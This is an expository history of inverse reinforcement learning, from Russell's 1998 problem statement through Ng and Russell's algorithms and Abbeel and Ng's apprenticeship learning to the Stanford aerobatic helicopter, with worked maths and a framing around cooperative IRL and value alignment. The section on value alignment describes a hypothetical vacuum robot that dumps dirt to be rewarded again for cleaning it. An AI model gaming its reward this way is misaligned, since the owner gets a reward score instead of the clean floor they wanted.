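# From Robot Apprenticeship to Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, 1998 to 2026

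## Teaching a robot by example, and the question in dispute

Learning from demonstration is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns a task from a person's examples. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this indirectly, by inferring the reward function that the person's behaviour serves. The reward function scores each state or action and so defines the task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Ng and Pieter Abbeel, at Stanford, then used the idea to train machines from expert demonstrations, including a helicopter that flew aerobatics. In 2016 Abbeel and Russell, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, recast IRL as a game between a human who knows the goal and a robot that does not. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning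 (CIRL) and offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's actions serve what people want.

People can do many things whose goal they cannot write down, and this is the practical difficulty behind the work. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. An engineer who wants a standard algorithm to drive the car must give each of these considerations a numerical weight, and the weights determine every trade-off, such as how much following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could specify those weights with any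 confidence. They note that the true reward may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness", but the algorithm needs it as a function of the states in the model. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating.

### Copying the expert

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use a demonstration, records what the expert did in each state and fits a function that predicts the action from the state. It needs no account of the goal. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevy van around 1990. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained it on live camera images, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, with the human driver's current steering direction as the correct output. After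 about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road not used in training.

Pomerleau saw that this scheme didn't teach the network how to recover when the van drifted to one side. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the examples didn't include drift, but a network driving by itself will sometimes drift. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 more in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road, and to correct the steering direction to match. This dealt with drift, but not with every problem caused by copying without a goal. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer mostly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch now on its left, it swerved from side to side.

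Drift can make the expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a copy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in states the expert visited. A slip can carry it into states the expert never showed, where every remaining step may go wrong. In a task of T steps, the first slip can come at any step and spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if no error led to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and point out that some problems reach it.

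They also saw this happen in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A controller that copied a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In their alternative, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. After 15 rounds, with one lap of data per round, the kart no longer fell. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the copying controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching it and so never had to get free.

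*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic penalty comes partly from the analysis and the choice of training loss. The penalty grows only linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic, the copier uses the same policy at every time step, and training uses the logarithmic loss. Copying is harder for robots because steering angles and motor commands are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, a smooth, deterministic copier can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself.

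Engineers have found ways around compounding error. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why two common methods work. A robot can commit to a short run of actions before it looks again, which is enough when the system is stable without feedback. Alternatively, the people collecting the data can add noise to the expert's actions, so that the demonstrations include some recoveries. Behavioural cloning remains one of the most popular ways to train robots, and compounding error is still a standard worry about it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) cites it as a usual reason for having robots commit to long runs of actions, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same analysis to agents built on language models.

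Copying therefore did not fail and give way to inferring rewards. The impossibility result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to IRL when the algorithm has only the expert's data and no further contact with the environment. A learner can overcome this limit if it knows how the world responds to its actions, and Abbeel and Ng's method assumes a model of the world to plan in. But they sought the reward mainly because traffic is never the same twice, so a car cannot simply replay the expert's path, and because they regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

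### Decisions, beliefs and games

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that say where each action is likely to lead, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

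V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states it passes through and E stands for the average over chance. The reward may also depend on the action, as it does in what follows.

For example, a car behind a lorry can follow it or overtake. Following gives a reward of 1 per step. Overtaking gives 0 for that step and 2 for every step afterwards, because the car is then on open road. Every move succeeds. With γ = 0.9, following for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and overtaking is worth 0.9 × (2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …) = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the best policy is to overtake. With γ = 0.4, later rewards count for much less, and following is better, at 1.67 against 1.33 for overtaking.

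With γ back at 0.9, suppose the driver is nervous and scores the act of overtaking at −10 instead of 0. The value of overtaking drops to 8, so following, at 10, is best. A behavioural clone of this driver would follow lorries, but nothing it had learned would determine what to do behind a tractor so slow that following it earns nothing, so the habit may not transfer. The reward function does transfer, because a machine that had it could work out that following is worth 0 and overtaking is still worth 8, so even this driver would pull out.

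An observer of the car cannot see the −10, however, and has to reason back to it from what the driver does. A robot's belief is its probability distribution over what the human might want, and Bayes' rule says how the belief should change with evidence. Suppose the robot starts out thinking a nervous driver and a calm one equally likely. It expects a nervous driver to stay behind a lorry 70 per cent of the time and a calm one 10 per cent of the time. It then sees the driver stay behind. The probability that the driver is nervous becomes

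(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875.

One observation has moved the belief from 50 per cent to 87.5.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, so the agent must act on a belief about it. Gathering information can therefore be worth the time it takes, even if it earns no reward directly. For example, asking the driver a question may delay the agent briefly but lead to better choices afterward.

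In a shared-payoff game, two or more players each choose their own actions and all receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. They can still do badly, because one may not know something another knows, or may wrongly guess what another will do.

A player's best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. Two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best pair. Suppose two friends each gain 10 by meeting at the station, 6 by meeting at the café and nothing by missing each other. If each expects the other to go to the café, neither can do better by going to the station, even though both would gain more by meeting there.

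### What "value alignment" meant in 2016

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener discussed machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He wrote that we had better be sure we have given such a machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment for the death of his son in a factory. Another was a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

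The 2016 paper slightly shortens Wiener's sentence and omits the one before it, which is arguably more apt. In the omitted sentence, Wiener describes two agencies, foreign to each other, that pursue a common purpose with incomplete communication about what that purpose is, and he expects the results to be unsatisfactory. Apart from the pessimism, his description closely resembles the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later defined.

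They add two illustrations. The first is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. The second, from the 2010 edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, is a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again, endlessly. The arithmetic is the same as for the lorry. If each cleaning earns 1, each dumping earns 0, each takes one step and γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans once and stops collects 1, while a robot that alternates collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. The algorithm works correctly, but the reward is for cleaning, and the owner wanted a clean floor.

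"Value alignment" therefore has a narrow meaning in this paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it with the economist's problem of designing incentives for an employee, except that in their view a machine has no desires of its own. They attribute a machine's misalignment entirely to missing information, since people who could specify the correct reward function could program it in. Their definition involves one human, who has a reward function, and one robot, which should act to increase that reward without having been told what it is. The definition does not cover the possibility that a machine trained on the right reward might come to pursue something else, and the paper leaves groups of people with competing objectives to later work.

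The engineers of 2004 and the alignment researchers of 2016, Abbeel among both, started from the same fact, that people cannot reliably write down the reward they care about. The dispute is over how much changed in between. On one reading, the 2016 game is a new problem because the human is also a player, with a reason to teach, and the goal is to work out what human and robot should do together. On the other, it is robot learning from demonstration, built from ideas roboticists already had and relabeled as alignment. Each side can cite the 2016 paper, which proposes a formal definition of value alignment but also treats apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng's term for learning to perform as well as an expert by watching one, as a subclass of the new game.

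## 1998 to 2000: recovering a reward from behaviour

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory, Russell (1998) posed the problem of IRL. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances, and may also have measurements of what the agent senses and a model of the environment. The observer must work out which reward function the agent is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the machine receives a reward for what it does and learns by trial and error how to collect more.

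Part of the motive came from biology. Researchers in the 1990s used reinforcement learning to model how bees forage and how birds learn to sing. Such a model needs a reward function, which biologists can't observe directly. A bee trades nectar against flight time and the danger from wind and predators, at rates the biologist doesn't know. Russell also cited two papers on the gaits of horses, one about energy use and one about a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. Saving energy and sparing the legs are different goals, and it takes evidence to tell which one a horse is pursuing.

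In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two motives for recovering a reward from behaviour, both of which appear in lecture slides on the paper. One was to understand animal and human behaviour, and the slides quote their view that the reward behind it is "an unknown to be ascertained through empirical investigation". The other came from engineering, where a designer may have only a rough idea of the right reward, a difficulty that Abbeel and Ng later illustrated with highway driving.

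Both motives assume that the reward is useful once found. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports Russell's earlier argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. The phrase Abbeel and Ng used for this idea in 2004 had already appeared in the 2000 paper, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

### The same question in control theory and economics

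Control engineers had asked a version of this question more than thirty years earlier. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to a reward function. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic losses. In the 1960s NASA also supported research that applied the inverse problem to a person working manual controls, assuming that the operator was already doing something optimally.

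Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then showed that every linear system with simple (nondynamic) feedback is optimal for some quadratic index, provided the index may include a term that multiplies state by control. For systems of this kind, an engineer therefore can't tell a good controller from a clumsy one by checking whether it is optimal for some such index, because both are.

Economists were also inferring objectives from choices. Russell's 1998 paper cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 paper on estimating firms' demand for labour when the firms plan ahead rationally, and John Rust's 1994 paper "Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality?". Economists call this work structural estimation. They assume that a decision-maker is solving an MDP or something like it, and look for the costs and preferences that would make the observed choices sensible. Russell acknowledges the connection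 in a later essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

Some roboticists never took up the new name. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of notes on learning from demonstration, uses "inverse optimal control", which it describes as the older and more widely used term. Arora and Doshi say that inverse optimal control aims at a policy and IRL at a reward, but this doesn't fit Kalman, who started with the policy and wanted the performance index. The two fields are better distinguished by their input, since Kalman worked from the formula of a linear control law and needed no data, whereas Ng and Russell allowed any finite MDP and went on to work from recorded behaviour. Even so, IRL was partly an old problem under a new name, a complaint that could later be made about the game of 2016.

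### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell begin with an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and everything about a finite MDP except its reward. The reward depends only on the state, whereas in the lorry example it also depended on the action. To keep the notation short, a1 stands for whichever action the policy takes in each state.

Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each state the agent may be in and a column for each state where it may land. Let R be the list of rewards and V the list of values, with one entry per state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the place where a1 leads:

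V = R + γP_a1 V

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so each row gives the expected discounted number of visits the agent makes to each state from one starting state.

Now let the agent take some other action a once and then return to a1. It collects the same reward for the state it is in, so the only difference is where it lands. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure of this kind pays, from any state, which means that P_a1 V is at least as large as P_a V in every row. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this step from Bellman's optimality condition. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's result:

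(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

From right to left, the formula converts the rewards into long-run values, then compares the values of the states that a1 leads to with those that a leads to. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the policy is the only optimal one if the inequality is strict throughout.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how little this pins down. The agent can go to either state, or stay where it is, and every move succeeds. It moves from A to B and then stays at B, and γ = 0.9. Here a1 means "be at B next" and the only alternative means "be at A next". The matrix (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ has the rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), so

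V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)

V(B) = 10R(B)

In both states, choosing a1 over the alternative means landing at B instead of A. The condition is therefore V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0. This difference equals R(B) − R(A), so the behaviour fits every reward function with R(B) ≥ R(A). The agent may like B and be indifferent to A, with R(B) = 1 and R(A) = 0, or it may dislike both but dislike A more, with R(B) = −1 and R(A) = −2. Rewards of zero everywhere also fit, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no reason to avoid B.

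This ambiguity matters when the world changes, and coping with change was the reason for wanting the reward. An observer who only wants to predict the same agent in the same world can ignore it. Suppose a door opens from B to a third state, C, where the agent can stay for ever at a reward known to be 0. An agent with rewards of 1 at B and 0 at A would stay at B, while one with −1 at B and −2 at A would leave at once, even though the two behaved identically before the door opened. Russell stated the problem in terms of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", and variety would help here because the agent's choice at the door would rule out one of the two reward functions.

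Russell observed the ambiguity in 1998, though Arora and Doshi credit his later work with Ng as the first to notice it. Kalman must have expected it too, since he asked for all the indices. More data on the same behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the problem ill-posed, even when the agent acts partly at random and the observer knows the exact probability of each action. For any values the observer assigns to the states, some reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

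### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell dealt with the surplus of answers by adding preferences of their own. They favoured rewards under which the agent's choices look clearly right, so that any departure from the policy costs as much as possible, and they favoured simple rewards, with zeros in most states. For a finite MDP with a known policy, they chose R to maximise

Σ [Q(s, a1) − the best Q(s, a) for any other a] − λ Σ |R(s)|

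where both sums run over the states and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The number λ sets the price of complexity. R must also satisfy the optimality condition and stay within fixed bounds, since otherwise the observer could inflate the margin for ever by multiplying all the rewards. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

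In the two-state world, the margin is 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)) in each state, or 1.8 × (R(B) − R(A)) in total. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the program returns 1 for B and −1 for A whenever λ is below 1.8. Above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and the program returns zero for both states. If the agent's true rewards were −0.5 at B and −1 at A, the program would still assign B a positive reward for λ below 1.8, and would wrongly predict what the agent does at the door to C.

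The two preferences are therefore assumptions about agents, and the behaviour gives no evidence for them. The preference for large margins seems especially doubtful for the agents that interested Russell, which balance several considerations. A driver who weighs speed against safety may often be close to indifferent between two actions, and the heuristic will make a slight preference look strong. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell allowed for other heuristics. Later researchers turned to Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods, which handle the ambiguity with probabilities. The preference for sparse rewards has lasted, though, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses it to single out a reward.

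When there are too many states to list, a table of rewards is no use. Ng and Russell then wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

In driving, φ₁ might record a collision and φ₂ whether the car is in the right-hand lane. The observer now looks for d weights. Values are also weighted sums with the same weights, so the optimality condition stays linear. An infinite state space yields infinitely many inequalities, so the program checks them only at a finite sample of states. The policy may also not be exactly optimal under any combination of the chosen features, so the program allows violations but counts each at double weight.

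Both of these methods need the complete policy, which an observer of a real driver or a real bee will not have. For this case Ng and Russell gave a procedure that needs only recorded trajectories and the ability to simulate the agent's world:

1. Start with a random policy as the only rival to the expert.
2. For the expert and for each rival, estimate the discounted total of every feature by averaging over many trajectories. Any choice of weights then gives an estimated value for each policy.
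3. Use a linear program to find the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of the rivals.
4. Find the best policy for the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the rivals, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the newest policy does about as well as the expert. Each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, so the method takes a lot of computation. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng tried to match the discounted totals in step 2 directly.

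### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested their methods on small simulated problems. In the simplest, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, the only square with a reward. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves at random. As Ng and Russell raised λ, the recovered reward became simpler. In a later reproduction, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the programmer Shaz-5 also recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy.

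For continuous states, they used the mountain car, a standard simulated problem about a car in a valley. In one version, the car loses a point per step until it reaches the top of the hill. In the other, it earns a point for being in an area at the bottom. The program had to reconstruct the reward as a weighted sum of 26 features, which were evenly spaced bell-shaped curves.

The procedure for recorded trajectories was tested on a harder problem. An agent moved around a unit square in noisy steps of 0.2 and earned a reward only in a 0.2 by 0.2 area in one corner. The observer had to find 225 weights, one for each feature in a 15 by 15 array, and used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. The best policy for the recovered reward disagreed with the best policy for the true reward by 3 to 10 per cent, but the two did not differ significantly in quality when measured by the true reward.

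That last comparison is the fair one for a machine meant to do the expert's job. Rescaling a reward function, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged, so Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward rather than how far apart the two reward functions are. The result is less encouraging for the biological motive, because a biologist wants the bee's actual reward and gains little from a machine that forages equally well. The demonstrators in these tests were also simulated agents, not bees or people, and they actually maximised a reward that the experimenters had written.

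### What the setting assumes

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the agent acts optimally. Rust's title had already questioned whether people do, and The Gradient reports that Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further work. Mittal (2023), in a student's review of the paper, lists other questions they left open, including environments that the agent can only partly observe and errors in measuring the agent's actions.

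The observer in this setting is passive and asks no questions, and the agent behaves as if nobody were watching. These assumptions are reasonable when the agent is a bee, but a person training a robot has an interest in being understood. Russell later counted the robot's passivity as a flaw in using IRL for value alignment. Making coffee efficiently in front of a robot may teach it less than explaining the steps or showing it where the spare coffee is.

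The problem also doesn't cover what the observer should do once it has a reward function. A biologist who works out how much a bee values nectar doesn't start to want nectar. But if a robot learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning and maximises that reward as its own, it will want coffee for itself, which is the other flaw Russell describes. This causes no trouble in apprenticeship learning, because the machine takes over the expert's task and should want what the expert wanted. A robot that works beside a person needs a further rule for whose reward to pursue.

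Nothing in the aims or references of these papers suggests that worry about dangerous AI prompted them. In the abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell propose two uses, acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising, and do not mention danger from machines. Russell's 1998 references cover animal behaviour, economics, probabilistic reasoning and reinforcement learning, but include nothing on risk from AI, such as Wiener's warning of 1960. Russell later made the connection explicit in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where IRL is part of a proposal for keeping superintelligent machines under human control. However, Ng and Russell had already described a designer with only a rough idea of the right reward in 2000, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would blame misalignment on the same missing information in 2016.

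## 2004 to 2010: apprenticeship learning and the Stanford helicopter

Ng and Russell wanted to recover the reward function itself, and they judged it by the policy it led to. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng kept most of the loop that Ng and Russell had used for recorded trajectories, but their goal was a machine that performs about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, whether or not anyone learns what that standard is. This goal is more modest than recovering the reward, and they proved that their algorithm reaches it.

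### Matching the expert's totals

The machine knows the transition probabilities of an MDP but has no reward function. An engineer supplies k features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in every state. Abbeel and Ng assume, as Ng and Russell did for large problems, that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w*·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, w* is the list of the expert's weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The engineer knows the features but not the weights. To fix the scale, the absolute values of the weights must add up to at most 1.

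The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is then V = w*·μ(π), so k numbers are enough to measure how good it is by the expert's standard, however many states there are. The machine estimates the expert's own totals, μ_E, by averaging over recorded trajectories. The expert must be trying to maximise the reward but doesn't have to succeed.

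Suppose the machine finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The difference in value between the two is then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two arrows can't exceed the product of their lengths. The second holds because the limit on scale keeps w* no longer than 1. Nothing in the argument depends on what the weights actually are, so the machine can match the expert's performance without knowing them.

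The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that put the expert ahead of every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

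Step 2 is the IRL step, a guess at what the expert is trying to achieve. It closely resembles Ng and Russell's version, but limiting the length of w turns their linear program into a quadratic one. The same quadratic program trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version, which stores the closest point to μ_E found so far and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the next w. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later recast the matching problem as a game.

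When the loop stops, no permitted weights put the expert more than ε ahead of every policy on the list. At least one listed policy therefore comes within ε of the expert under the true weights w*, but nobody knows which one because w* is unknown. The engineer can pick a policy that seems acceptable. Alternatively, the machine can find the weighted average of the listed totals that lies closest to μ_E and use its proportions as probabilities to choose one policy at random before it starts, then follow that policy to the end. On average, the resulting totals are within ε of the expert's, so the guarantee applies, and the mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

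Choosing among policies at random can produce behavior quite unlike the expert's. Suppose the features record only which lane the car is in. An expert who changes lanes halfway through every trip then has the same totals, on average, as a machine that picks a lane at random, with suitable probabilities, and stays in it for the whole trip. The two are equally good under the assumed reward, though a passenger might prefer one of them.

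In the earlier example with two states, A and B, the expert moves from A to B and stays there, and γ = 0.9. With one feature per state, the expert's totals are 1 for A and 9 for B. If the machine's first policy is to stay at A, its totals are 10 and 0. The weights that most favour the expert are −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B, and they give a margin of 12.7. The best policy for those weights is to go to B and stay there. Its totals are also 1 and 9, so the margin falls to zero and the loop stops.

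The expert's true weights could have been −0.67 for A and −0.33 for B. The machine would then have the wrong sign for B and still earn exactly what the expert earns, −3.64. Abbeel and Ng note that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, and that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the reward. If it became possible to move from B to a third state worth 0, this expert would leave B, while a machine that replanned with its recovered weights would stay. The guarantee covers only the MDP in which the machine matched the expert, so it doesn't secure transfer to new situations, which was the original appeal of learning a reward.

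The guarantee also means that the lottery's value can be at most ε above or below the expert's, so a machine that matches a mediocre expert will be mediocre. An engineer who picks from the list by hand might do better. This mattered in practice for the helicopter, because its pilot could not fly the hardest manoeuvres perfectly.

### Rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after at most

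n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". The proof is geometric. As long as the machine's closest mixture is more than ε from the expert, the next policy brings it closer by at least a fixed proportion, and the starting distance can't exceed √k/(1 − γ). A second theorem deals with the fact that the machine has only an estimate of μ_E. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

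m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations.

These worst-case figures are very cautious. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum possible return), the proof gives an upper limit of about 11,000 rounds, and a 95 per cent guarantee requires about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's driving test also had 15 features, but it used only 30 rounds and a single demonstration.

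The formulas are useful mainly because neither contains the number of states. In lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng, Kathy Ge adds that the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on how complicated the expert's policy is. Behavioural cloning, by contrast, has to learn the policy, which may be complicated even when the goal is simple.

But someone must choose the right features. If the true reward includes something the features miss, the machine's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest amount missed in any state. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action would cover any reward, but the number of features, k, would then be enormous and the bounds would be much less useful. They left automatic feature selection to later work.

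### A grid and a motorway

The first experiment used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of having a positive reward. The expert was a program that followed the optimal policy, and the features indicated which region the agent was in.

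Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three methods that copied the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either taking the expert's most frequent action there or choosing actions at random in proportion to how often the expert took them. The apprenticeship algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first method needed. The two regional methods never reached that level, because one rule per region can't express the expert's policy. When Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, their algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations.

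The comparison favoured their method in two ways. Their algorithm had the transition probabilities and could plan with them, which the copiers could not do. It also had features that fitted the true reward exactly, while the first copier had to fill in a table of 16,384 squares one visit at a time. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge the first advantage and say they were counting only the expert demonstrations needed. Their result is good evidence that a learner needs few demonstrations when the reward is simple and it has a model of the world, but weaker evidence about a learner that must also learn how the world works.

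For the second experiment they built a driving simulator. The car travels at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other cars, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record its position across the road and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and "nasty", which hits as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds they chose a policy by inspection.

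Abbeel and Ng judged qualitatively that the learned drivers resembled their teachers in every case. Nobody had specified a true reward to score the results against, but they could compare how much time each teacher and machine spent in each lane and in collision. The nice teacher and the machine that learned from it both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, and the teacher never crashed while the machine almost never did. The nasty teacher was in collision 12 per cent of the time and its machine 13 per cent, although the machine spent less time in the middle lane, 32 per cent against the teacher's 47.

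The recovered weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a negative weight for the nice driver and a large positive one for the nasty driver. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, and the weights for those lanes were nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Someone reading the weights to learn what this driver wanted would miss that preference, even though the machine drove much as the driver did.

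### Flips, rolls and funnels

The Stanford helicopter project began without apprenticeship learning. In *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a model of a helicopter's dynamics to data and used it to train a controller to hover. A Stanford project page dates a film of sustained upside-down hovering to December 2003. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues reported continuous flips and rolls and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its tail or its nose towards the centre.

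They needed a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. They built it from data recorded while a human pilot flew, because many reinforcement learning algorithms learn such a model by deliberately trying unfamiliar actions, which would crash a helicopter. For the flips and rolls, the data came from five minutes of upright flight in which the pilot swept each of the four controls back and forth. Linear regression on these data gave equations that predict the helicopter's acceleration and rotation from its current motion and the control inputs. Apart from gravity, the forces on a helicopter, described relative to its own body, don't depend on which way up it is, so the model built from upright flight also worked for upside-down flight.

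The researchers then designed a controller in simulation and tried it on the real helicopter. If it failed, they added the data from the failed flight to the model and tried again. Abbeel and Ng had already proved that this procedure reaches expert performance in a reasonable number of attempts, assuming that some setting of the model's coefficients is exactly right. Abbeel, Coates and Ng later called this assumption highly unlikely to hold for a helicopter, but in practice the procedure took at most three attempts.

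Differential dynamic programming (DDP) produced the controller. If a system's dynamics are linear and its reward penalises squared errors, a computer can find the best policy exactly, and that policy adjusts each control in proportion to the errors. A helicopter's dynamics aren't linear, so DDP approximates them repeatedly. It simulates the flight that the current policy would produce, replaces the dynamics near that flight with a linear approximation, finds the best policy for that approximation, and repeats the process with the new policy.

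This failed at first for the flips because the researchers had written the target trajectory by hand, and it was too far from anything a helicopter could fly. They solved this by starting with false dynamics, under which the simulated helicopter moved almost automatically to its target, and gradually changing them into the real ones.

The reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position and orientation, squared control inputs, and squared changes in those inputs between moments. The 2004 algorithm addressed the problem of how heavily to penalise each. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, so they chose the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, raised or lowered the weights on those features, and flew again, "following the philosophy,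 but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm.

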